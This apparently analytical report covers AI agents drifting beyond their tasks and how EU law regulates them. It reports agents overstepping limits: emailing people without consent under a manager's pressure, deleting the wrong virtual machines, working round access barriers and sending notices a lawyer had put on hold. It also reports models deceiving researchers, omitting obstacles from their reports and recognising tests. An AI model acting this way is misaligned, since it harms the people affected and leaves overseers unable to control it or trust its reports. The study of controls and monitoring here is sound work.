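
The manager wanted more contacts, and the agent could find more by dropping a condition from its search. Voroshilov concludes that the agent dropped whichever condition added the most contacts, regardless of its legal weight. He bases this on two versions of the database that differ only in how well the firm had recorded consent.

| Database | Eligible | Pool without the investor condition | Pool without the consent condition | What the agent dropped |
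|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 14 | 94 | 140 | The investor condition |
| Version with less recorded consent | 8 | 19 | 140 | Consent, in all 15 runs |

The second database fits this explanation. Dropping the investor condition would have added only 11 people, while dropping consent added 132. But the main database contradicts it, because the agent kept the consent condition there even though dropping it would have produced the larger pool.

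Both results also fit another explanation, that the agent may have protected consent as long as it could find a respectable number some other way. In that case, the legal weight of the condition did play a part. The search method may also explain the results. Some clients' investor status appeared only in the notes, so a search that filtered on the investor field would have missed them. Two databases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

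The same agent with the same instructions broke different rules depending on the firm's records. A firm therefore can't learn from a test at another firm which of its own rules the agent is most likely to break.

### The four controls

Voroshilov then added controls to the worst condition, with vague instructions and six messages.

| Controls in place | Runs (of 15) that searched too widely | Blocked attempts to email ineligible people, per run | Runs (of 15) that emailed ineligible people |
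|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | None possible | 13 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Purpose, ledger and pre-action check | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Ledger and pre-action check | 15 | 2–12 | 0 |

With all four controls, the agent emailed exactly the 14 eligible clients in 13 of 15 runs. In one of the other two runs, it searched too narrowly. In the other, it was stricter than the controls required and left out three clients because their consent had no date.

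The experiment never tested the purpose statement, the permission limit or the ledger alone, so it does not establish Voroshilov's claim that each control is sufficient on its own.

#### Purpose

The purpose control is a statement of the authorised task that software shows the model at every turn. The best evidence for it comes from the runs without the permission limit. The agent still searched too widely in 11 of those runs, but it never tried to email an ineligible person, so the pre-action check had nothing to block.

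The agent breached its limits in 4 of 15 runs when they appeared only once, in the standing instructions, and in none of 15 runs when they were repeated. Repeating the limits may therefore help, although the difference could still be due to chance ($p \approx 0.10$). The agent might also breach repeated limits occasionally. Even with an 18% breach rate, it would complete 15 runs without a breach about one time in 20, since $0.82^{15} \approx 0.05$.

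The statement is only a paragraph long, but someone at the firm has to know the rules well enough to write it and remember to update it. Voroshilov designed this control after seeing that the specified instructions worked, then tested it in the same simulation, so the test is not independent confirmation.

#### Permission

With the permission control, the contact search rejects any query that leaves out one of the three conditions, so the agent never sees the ineligible contacts. In one run, the agent told the manager that it could not browse the wider set of contacts.

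Voroshilov tested this control only in combination with the other three, but the reasoning behind it is strong. An agent cannot email people whose addresses it cannot get, however it interprets its instructions. The control works only if no other tool exposes the same addresses and the records are correct, so a real firm would have to check both. The search will return anyone whose consent is wrongly recorded as "yes".

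The change affects only one tool, so it should take little work to build, but it makes the agent less flexible. If the firm later wanted the same agent to invite prospective clients to an event, somebody would have to write a second set of rules for the search.

#### Ledger

The ledger is an audit trail that records, for each step, what the agent was allowed to do and what it did. It did not affect the agent's behaviour, and Voroshilov did not expect it to.

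Each email in the simulation was well written and had the right figures. A compliance officer who read them one by one would have found nothing wrong, because the breach was in who received them. Hong Kong's securities regulator requires a person to review a language model's output in high-risk uses, but that person could miss this kind of breach. Without a ledger, the firm would have had only a folder of sent emails to show the regulator. The ledger would also have recorded the times when the agent came under pressure and refused. Keeping a ledger takes few resources, but someone has to read it.

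#### Pre-action check

The pre-action check compares each email with the authorised purpose just before it is sent and blocks any that fall outside that purpose. It is the only control tested almost on its own, because the ledger used alongside it does not influence the agent. The agent tried to email ineligible people between two and 12 times per run, and the check blocked every attempt.

Without a stated purpose, the check still kept the firm within the law, which is not surprising because it enforces essentially the same conditions that Voroshilov used to score the runs. The drawbacks are more informative. The agent kept trying and failing, so these runs took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 when all four controls were in place. Two runs reached nobody, not even the eligible clients.

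Voroshilov concludes from the step counts that stating the purpose early costs about half as much as blocking actions late. That is plausible for the bill from the model developer, but it leaves out the hours staff would spend cleaning up records and writing rules, which might well be the larger expense for a firm of 38 people.

### How far the result reaches

Voroshilov calls the study an existence proof, meaning it shows that such a failure can happen but does not measure how often it happens in real firms. One person, who has a commercial interest in AI governance advice in Hong Kong, designed the simulation, wrote the manager's messages and scored the results. However, the code and logs are public, and Voroshilov discloses the study's mistakes. Voroshilov threw out 51 pilot runs after finding faults in the test system. Because of one fault, the system returned the entire database whenever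 the agent misspelled a field name, so the agent treated unfiltered contacts as filtered. An early version of the analysis also counted blocked emails as sent, which reversed the results for the controls.

The design leaves out some useful comparisons. No run combined vague instructions with a manager who applied no pressure, so it is unclear how much of the 13 in 15 came from the pressure. Voroshilov also deliberately kept the law and compliance out of both sets of instructions. One general sentence, such as "email only people we may lawfully contact", might have prevented many of the breaches. The manager also never gave a clear answer, whereas a real manager who replied "only clients who have consented" would have removed much of the ambiguity.

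Almost all the runs used deepseek-chat, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with vague instructions and a limit of 40 steps. Both of these runs widened their search to 227 contacts, of whom 213 were ineligible, and one had emailed 28 ineligible people when it reached the step limit. The failure is therefore not limited to one model, but both models were well behind the best of late 2026, and nobody has tested the controls on any model other than deepseek-chat.

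In most earlier research on goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal, written limits helped but were not enough. As Voroshilov recounts, Arike and colleagues gave an agent conflicting goals in a simulated trading environment and found that firmly telling it to pursue only the assigned one reduced drift in every model they tested. When Scheurer and colleagues put a simulated trading agent under ordinary workplace pressure, a written ban on a particular kind of misconduct made that misconduct less common but did not stop it.

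A newer paper, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), found that recent models resist direct pressure but can inherit goal drift when they continue work that a weaker agent has begun. If a company runs several agents and replaces an old one halfway through a job, the new agent might therefore inherit the old one's mistakes.

Voroshilov measured only one way a task can grow, a widening audience. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, covers others, such as turning a recommendation into an action or a temporary measure into a standing policy. In its tests, an agent that receives a new goal partway through a task should prepare only what the original task covers and ask for confirmation before going further.

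### Whether newer models stay within their tasks

The leading models have improved since GPT-4o, though not steadily. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the models OpenAI released in July went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than their predecessor, although the rates were low. In one case from a simulation of the company's internal use, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them and, like the PocketOS agent, chose a destructive way round the obstacle. It picked three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code.

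OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a large improvement in September. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data, first without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval and then with one.

| Model | Bad outcomes without the policy | Bad outcomes with the policy |
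|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The written policy more than halved the older model's rate but had little effect on the newer model's. If the pattern carries over to Meridian Bay Capital, a model from late 2026 might do much better with vague instructions than deepseek-chat did. It might infer that marketing requires consent, but it could not infer a limit that was the firm's own choice, such as a decision to send this quarter's update only to Professional Investors.

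OpenAI also examined why its models overstep in coding work. It attributes this to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to assume that an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly ruled it out. An agent with that tendency would behave much as Voroshilov's agent did without written limits. In a separate test of how models respond to barriers such as an "access denied" error, GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of those situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would probably have stopped some of the attempts.

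OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra produced 74.7% fewer unintended outcomes in a workplace evaluation than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This result needs outside confirmation because OpenAI was comparing its own product with a competitor's. A bigger problem is that GPT-6 Astra often detects when it is being tested. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way.

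The next version did worse. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's tests found the problem before any customer had the model. A firm like Meridian Bay Capital could hardly run such tests itself, and its written limits would not have helped it choose between versions.

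In November OpenAI released two more models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting what they had done. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests. The omissions are a good reason for software to keep the ledger, since a manager who relies on the agent's own report may never hear what went wrong. In a later post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he called "mission creep" common in everyday use, though this is one commentator's impression.

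Where a company puts its written limits may matter as much as whether it has any. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the older GPT-5.5 worked as an agent on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing down a company. The founder asked it to tell investors how much they would get back. A lawyer's note on the laptop said to send nothing until the lawyer had approved the figure, but the agent seems to have opened the folder containing the note only after emailing all 11 investors. It then went on helping the founder hide a suspicious payment, although in another run it refused to send the notice at all.

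Lynch and colleagues were deliberately looking for failures, and they caution that 20 runs per model can show that a behaviour recurs but cannot rank the models. Still, the lawyer's clear written limit did not stop the first emails. If the email software had required the lawyer's approval, it would not have mattered when the agent read the note.

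## How the EU AI Act applies to agents

EU law requires companies to build in controls of this kind for some uses of AI. The EU AI Act bans a few practices and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose whom to hire. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and it places few requirements on most other uses. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, including the language models that agents run on.

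### Why an agent is an "AI system"

The Act does not define agents. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that pays refunds to customers fits this definition because it infers what to do from a customer's message, acts without a person approving each step, and moves money.

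Nannini and colleagues think legislators left out the definition deliberately. Legislators described AI systems by what they do rather than how engineers build them, to avoid amending the law whenever designs changed. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also treats the existing definitions as "sufficient to cover AI agents", although it calls the Commission's thinking about agents "only preliminary".

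Few duties apply to a system just because it counts as an AI system. Most depend on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

### When the duties apply

The Act took effect in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. In June 2026 the EU's legislators adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties, largely because the technical standards for them were late. The table combines dates from the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

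| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models (those with models already on the market have until 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including telling people that they are dealing with AI; the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can enforce the rules in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
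| 2 December 2027 | Duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

### An agent that handles refunds

Suppose a retailer's agent reads complaints, looks up orders and pays refunds. To classify it, the provider first checks whether it engages in any banned practice. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. An agent that tricked elderly customers into dropping valid claims might break these bans, but only if it was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

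The provider then checks whether the agent is high-risk. A system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education and access to essential services. Handling refunds is not one of these uses, so this agent is not high-risk.

The main remaining obligations are in Article 50, on transparency. The provider must design the agent so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 go further for agents, which must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting and identify themselves by default wherever they are reasonably likely to deal with a person. If the refund agent emails a courier to trace a parcel, it should therefore tell the courier's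 staff that it is an AI acting for the retailer. With some exceptions, the provider must also mark the agent's text so that software can detect that it is AI-generated.

Nannini and colleagues would extend transparency to everyone whose rights or interests the agent affects, including a customer whose account it changes through an API. That seems to stretch Article 50(1), which covers people who interact directly with the system, because such a customer might never do so.

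The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) do not bind courts, though Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape enforcement. In July, the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed their application until they were formally adopted in all EU languages. The guidelines' web page, last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and provides the translations.

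The retailer, as deployer, has few duties under the Act beyond helping its staff understand AI. The Act does not require anyone to test whether the agent pays the right refunds, limit its access to the payment system or have a person approve large sums. The coding agent at PocketOS would probably fall into the same category, so even full compliance with the Act would have done nothing to prevent the deletion.

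According to Nannini and colleagues, no EU law sets a general safety standard that an ordinary business agent has to meet before it goes on sale. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software, most of which apply from December 2027, but they cover attacks and vulnerabilities, not harm an agent causes in normal use. The EU's general product safety law probably does not cover software that is not part of a physical product.

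### An agent that screens job applicants

An employer might use an agent to read CVs, rank applicants, draft rejections and arrange interviews. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment and selection. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters. That tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because they rely on its scores as a primary input.

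A provider can avoid high-risk status if the system only carries out a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares material for an assessment. These exceptions do not apply if the system profiles people, meaning it evaluates their personal characteristics, for example to predict how they will perform.

| Task | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
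|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants | Yes | The ranking shapes who gets an interview |
| Running background checks that produce risk scores | Yes | The system profiles applicants |
| Confirming a professional licence against an official register | No | It confirms a fact and does no further filtering |
| Scheduling interviews | No | It is purely logistical |
| Acknowledging applications by email | No | It cannot affect who is selected |

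The employer's agent is high-risk because it ranks applicants, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from that status, so a company cannot use it to avoid being classified as high-risk.

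The European Commission's draft treats linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so dividing the work among several agents does not avoid high-risk classification. The interview scheduler keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not influence the assessment of an applicant. Nannini and colleagues ask whether an agent that delegates to three specialised sub-agents is one AI system or four. The draft partly settles this, because it bases high-risk classification on the agents' combined purpose.

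General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because their providers do not know how customers will use them. DLA Piper (2026) reports that companies regularly ask whether products such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft, such a product counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows, for example, a manager using the product to sort CVs.

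If the provider excludes recruitment and an employer uses the product to rank applicants anyway, the employer has changed the product's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. This could easily happen by accident in a company where employees have built thousands of agents for themselves. A manager who sets up a small agent to sort applications might make the company the provider of a high-risk system without its legal department knowing.

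The provider of the screening agent must meet the Act's technical requirements, run a quality management system, register the agent in an EU database, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. In most cases the provider assesses its own compliance, and no authority approves the agent in advance.

The employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with authority, monitor the agent and keep its logs. It must also tell applicants that it uses the agent and explain the agent's role in any decision that significantly affects them.

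### When the refund agent influences credit

Suppose the retailer also lets customers pay in instalments and starts using the refund agent's notes to decide who gets this option. Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness. It exempts systems used to detect financial fraud, so the agent could flag a suspected fraudster without becoming high-risk. If the retailer used the same flag to judge whether a customer is likely to pay, the exemption would probably no longer apply.

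Whether an agent influences a decision enough to count as high-risk depends on what it contributes. Mayer Brown explains that, under the draft guidelines, pointing a person to relevant data can be a preparatory task, while a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role". An agent that helps a credit officer look up a customer's past orders may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, while one that gives each customer a reliability score is much more likely to fall under them. The Act covers only the creditworthiness of natural persons, not of companies.

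The duties also depend on who made the change:

- If the provider advertises credit assessment as a feature, the provider has put a high-risk system on the market.
- If the retailer repurposes the agent itself, it becomes the provider.
- If the retailer passes the refund agent's notes to a separate credit agent, the draft guidelines treat the two as one system as long as their joint output materially influences individual decisions.

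A retailer that becomes a provider in this way will need information it does not have. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the original provider has to cooperate, and the Omnibus specifies that this includes sharing documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use. Many providers will presumably add such a clause, and a retailer that ignored it would take on all of a provider's duties without any right to the original provider's help.

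| | Refund agent | Refund agent that influences consumer credit | Applicant-screening agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | No | Yes, point 5(b) | Yes, point 4(a) |
| Provider's main duties | Disclose that it is AI; mark generated content | The same, plus all the high-risk requirements | The same, plus all the high-risk requirements |
| Deployer's main duties | Support staff's understanding of AI | Oversight, monitoring, logs, informing and explaining | Oversight, monitoring, logs, informing and explaining |
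| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights before use | No | Yes | Only for public bodies and private companies that provide public services |

As the last row shows, a retailer that scores customers for credit must assess how this could affect their fundamental rights and report the result to an authority. A private employer that screens thousands of applicants does not have to, although Gardhouse and colleagues consider the implications for fairness comparable.

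### What high-risk status requires of an agent

#### Risk management

Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. Nannini and colleagues argue that for an agent, this means deciding which actions it may take alone, which need a person's confirmation, and when it must pass a case to someone else. The provider of the screening agent might let it sort applications and arrange interviews alone, but not send a rejection.

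Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues think this leaves out harm that emerges only when agents interact with the real world. They cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which ended up raising margins at drivers' expense. But a provider can foresee some of these interactions. For example, job applicants already have an incentive to use AI to write CVs that appeal to the employer's AI, so a provider of a hiring system that ignored this would have a weak risk assessment.

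#### Logging

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Nannini and colleagues infer that an agent's log must let someone reconstruct how it reached a result, including which tools it called, which data it retrieved and what happened next. If an applicant complains, the employer could then check whether the agent read the whole CV or stopped after the first page.

The log will contain a lot of personal information about applicants, so it also has to comply with the GDPR's limits on collecting data. It would often be enough to record which document the agent opened and which version of the criteria it applied, without copying the CV itself.

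#### Human oversight

Under Article 14, the people overseeing an AI system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, override its output, and stop it safely. The Act requires this only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". It does not generally require a person to approve every action. Such a requirement would encourage reviewers to approve actions without reading them.

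Nannini and colleagues argue that instructions alone cannot secure oversight. A model's training data contains many examples of people and organisations evading supervision, and later training may have rewarded the model for getting round a check. Such a model might evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it, so they conclude that software outside the model has to impose the limits. This seems right, given how often agents in tests have ignored written rules.

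Nannini and colleagues also propose that when an action needs a person's approval, the software should hold back only the steps that depend on it, so that the rest of the work isn't delayed. The screening agent could go on arranging interviews for approved candidates while a batch of rejections waits for a recruiter. The software could also ask for closer review when an applicant's score is near the cut-off. They present this case-by-case adjustment as something Article 14 requires, but the text is looser, and a fixed rule that a recruiter reads every rejection could probably satisfy it too.

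Gardhouse and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that a stop button helps only if someone can tell in time that the agent should stop, and that reversing an action may be impossible. They also read the Act as requiring providers to design oversight measures without requiring deployers to carry them out. That reading may be too pessimistic, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and Article 14 allows the provider to leave some oversight measures to the deployer. If the provider's instructions called for a recruiter to read every rejection, an employer would have trouble defending a decision to skip this step.

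#### Accuracy and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the agent's accuracy in its instructions. Accuracy is harder to define for a shortlist of candidates than for a licence plate reading, because a shortlist has no single correct answer. The provider could measure how often the agent's choices match those of experienced recruiters, but a high score might only mean that the agent reproduces their prejudices. Measuring particular errors, such as missing a qualification that the CV states plainly, would be more informative.

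Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness, meaning stable behaviour under changing conditions, a better fit for agents. But they object that the Act treats it mainly as resistance to technical faults, to be achieved through backups and fail-safes. An agent can pursue its goal by unacceptable means without any technical fault.

The cybersecurity requirement makes least privilege a legal obligation. Nannini and colleagues argue that written instructions do not satisfy this requirement, and that the tool must not offer the forbidden action at all. An agent that summarises email, for example, should be able to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. An attacker can still trick an agent into misusing the access it is allowed. A screening agent needs to read CVs, so hidden text in a CV remains a danger even if the agent's permissions are perfect.

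### Duties on the model underneath

When an agent is built on a model bought from another company, the Act regulates the agent and the model separately. The agent's provider is responsible for the system. The model's developer must document the model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risk", must also test them with simulated attacks and other methods, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model can qualify by exceeding the Act's threshold for training compute. The European Commission can also designate models on other grounds, and says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive.

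A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. It requires them to assess four kinds of risk in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers must also test models as parts of larger systems with tools, which is much closer to how agents work than testing single answers. Gardhouse and colleagues find this part of the framework comparatively thorough. They counted 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta.

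These duties give the screening agent's provider only limited help. A biased shortlist is not among the four risks. The developer must give its customers a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, but the Act does not specify how much detail this requires. If the developer disclosed only that the model can reflect social biases, the provider would still not know whether the model marks down applicants with gaps in their employment.

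Most companies that build agents will not legally count as model developers. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's guidelines say that a company that trains an existing model further becomes a developer only if it uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Few employers or software firms use anywhere near that much to train a leading model further.

### When an agent's behaviour changes in use

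The provider of a high-risk system must assess it before it goes on the market and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A deployer who makes such a change becomes the provider.

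The concept comes from EU product law, where a change usually happens on a specific date. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a software update makes a product new if three conditions hold: the update changes the product's functions or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it alters the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then makes the updated product available. But an agent's behaviour can change without any update, a mismatch that Nannini and colleagues call the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

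The table applies their three types of change to the screening agent.

| Type of change | Example | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation that the provider planned | The agent looks up the employer's current job descriptions and chooses among tools on a documented list | No, if the provider tested and documented it |
| Continued learning | The provider retrains the model on recruiters' recent decisions | Possibly, unless the first assessment covered it |
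| Emergent drift | The agent saves notes on successful candidates, and these gradually tilt it towards graduates of a few universities | Hard to say, because nobody decided on a change and nobody may have noticed one |

A new version of the underlying model can change an agent's behaviour more than months of drift, but it is easier to deal with because the provider knows when it happens and can test the agent before switching. This assumes the provider controls when to switch, which it should secure in its contract with the model developer.

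The high-risk duties apply to systems in service before the relevant date only if their design then changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using a screening agent from 2027 without these duties as long as its design stays much the same. An old agent whose behaviour drifted without a change in design might also stay exempt, although it could pose the same risk as a new one.

### Whether a drifting agent can comply

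Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift in its behavior cannot currently be placed on the EU market. If the provider cannot tell whether the agent still behaves as it did when assessed, it cannot show that oversight, accuracy, logging and monitoring meet the Act's requirements.

This is premature as a description of the law in force. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to apply from that August. The Omnibus has since moved the date for standalone systems to December 2027. Until then, the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not keep such an agent off the market, though data protection and discrimination law still apply to it.

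For the period after that date, the reasoning is sound but proves less than it appears to, because it relies heavily on the word "untraceable". A provider that cannot know what its agent does will struggle to show that the agent complies, but how many agents are like this depends largely on their design. If a provider keeps the model version fixed, clears the agent's memory after each vacancy and allows it to use only tested tools, the agent has few ways to drift. Many companies already restrict their agents this tightly to make them reliable.

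Drift is harder to trace in an agent that keeps a memory, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the screening agent shortlisted 20% of applicants when the provider assessed it, and that the rate has slipped to 17%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the employer needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

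applications. With $p_0 = 0.20$ and $p_1 = 0.17$, this comes to roughly 1,340. An employer with 200 applicants a month would need almost seven months. If the drift affected only applicants over 50, and they made up a fifth of the total, it would take nearly three years. Even then, the employer could not be sure that the agent had changed, because the applicants might have.

A better method is to give the agent the same set of test applications every week and compare the results. The applicants then stay constant, and the provider can change one detail, such as age, to see whether the ranking changes. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, so that the provider can replay its behaviour and investigate when a measure crosses a set threshold. These snapshots would make such testing possible. The test has to include the agent's accumulated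 memory, since a fresh copy would not show the drift.

The Act also does not require perfect knowledge. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 allows for some remaining risk. A provider that ran such tests and acted on the results would have a reasonable case that it complied, even if it missed some small changes.

Nannini and colleagues' conclusion is most convincing for groups of agents that delegate to one another, keep memories for months and find new tools by themselves. They report that researchers have almost no validated methods for evaluating such systems. A provider that wanted to use one for recruitment in December 2027 would probably have to simplify it first.

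### Standards, guidance and enforcement

The AI Act uses imprecise words like "appropriate", and the EU relies on harmonised standards to make them concrete. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing seven main standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, risk management, data, bias, cybersecurity and two aspects of trustworthiness.

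The harmonised standards are behind schedule. By early 2026 only the draft on quality management had been through public consultation, and the risk management draft alone had received more than 400 requests for reconsideration. After the Omnibus vote in June, Gardhouse and colleagues still expected the standards in the fourth quarter of 2026. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is no substitute, because it does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 also deals mainly with risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to other people.

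Even the finished standards may omit features specific to agents. Nannini and colleagues found no coverage of agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up across sessions, or tools that an agent discovers while working. A provider could follow every standard and still have to work out for itself how to handle the risks these features create.

The European Commission has issued no separate guidelines on agents. Its draft guidelines on high-risk classification mention agents in a passage on linked systems, and its transparency guidelines discuss them in more detail. The consultation on the high-risk draft closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements and how to divide duties along the supply chain. The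 supply-chain guidelines could matter most for agents, because so many problems arise between one company's product and another's.

#### The case that the institutions are too weak

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's institutions can cope with agents, whatever the text requires. They think the Act relies too much on self-regulation. Industry supplies most of the people who write the standards, and the standards describe how to measure accuracy but set no minimum. Providers also classify their own systems, which is difficult even in good faith. In a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI, experts were unable to reach a conclusive classification for nearly 40%.

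The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and agents whose provider also developed the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most other agents. If OpenAI sold a refund agent built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a small firm's agent built on the same model would fall to a national authority. To investigate the small firm's agent, the national authority might need evidence about the model from OpenAI, whose model the AI Office supervises.

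The incident reporting rule has a similar weakness. A provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to its system. But harm from an agent may result from a combination of model, tools and settings, so in a case like PocketOS, each company could plausibly blame another.

Staffing is the most practical of these concerns. In late 2025 the AI Office had about 125 employees in six units, several of which do not work on enforcement. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Germany's draft law provided for 100 posts at its national authority, while other countries were still deciding. Gardhouse and colleagues compare these numbers with METR, a research organisation that employs about 30 people just to evaluate the risks of agents and advanced models. The comparison is not quite fair, because the AI Office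 can require developers to carry out evaluations and can pay outsiders to help. It has already invited bids for work on testing agent safety. But its staff still need to know enough to recognise a poor evaluation.

#### The case that the law can adapt

But a technology-neutral law arguably goes out of date more slowly, because it leaves such details to standards and guidance. Nannini and colleagues argue that the existing framework already covers the risks of agents in principle.

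Recent events support this view in part. In early 2026 it was unclear whether a provider could avoid high-risk status by describing a general-purpose agent in vague terms. The Commission answered this in a draft within months, and Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the "much-needed clarity". The Omnibus spelled out how a provider must help a customer who turns its system into a high-risk one. The Commission can also add new uses to Annex III without a new statute, under certain conditions.

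However, guidance cannot extend Article 9 to risks that the article excludes, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. Guidance can also arrive late. The Omnibus gave the standards bodies more time, but people who apply for jobs before December 2027 must wait longer for protection.

The Act leaves most of its enforcement to inspectors, and guidance cannot make up for a lack of them. A job applicant who suspects that an agent rejected them unfairly can complain to a national authority, but the Act gives them no right to sue the employer or the provider, so they have to rely on other laws to do that.

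## Data protection and financial rules when an agent does regulated work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in the EU and, in an amended form, in the UK. It covers almost anything a company does with information about identifiable people, so it applies to nearly every agent that deals with customers, applicants or staff. Financial rules apply to fewer companies but set more detailed requirements for how they run their business.

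Data protection and financial rules both place the duty on the firm that does the regulated work, whatever tools it uses. Reed and colleagues argue that this assumes the firm knows the risks its work creates and controls the staff and tools that do it. They think agents make both assumptions less reliable. Microsoft, which sells AI and cloud services to regulated firms, funded their project.

Suppose a UK bank tells an agent to find and help credit card customers who are struggling with their debts. The agent can search account records, read notes of phone calls, send messages and lower credit limits.

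### What the bank knows and what it controls

If the bank gave this task to employees, it would write a procedure, train them in it and ask them afterwards what they had done. But an agent has solution autonomy, meaning it chooses its own steps, so the bank cannot know in advance which accounts it will open, or why it will write to one customer and cut another's limit.

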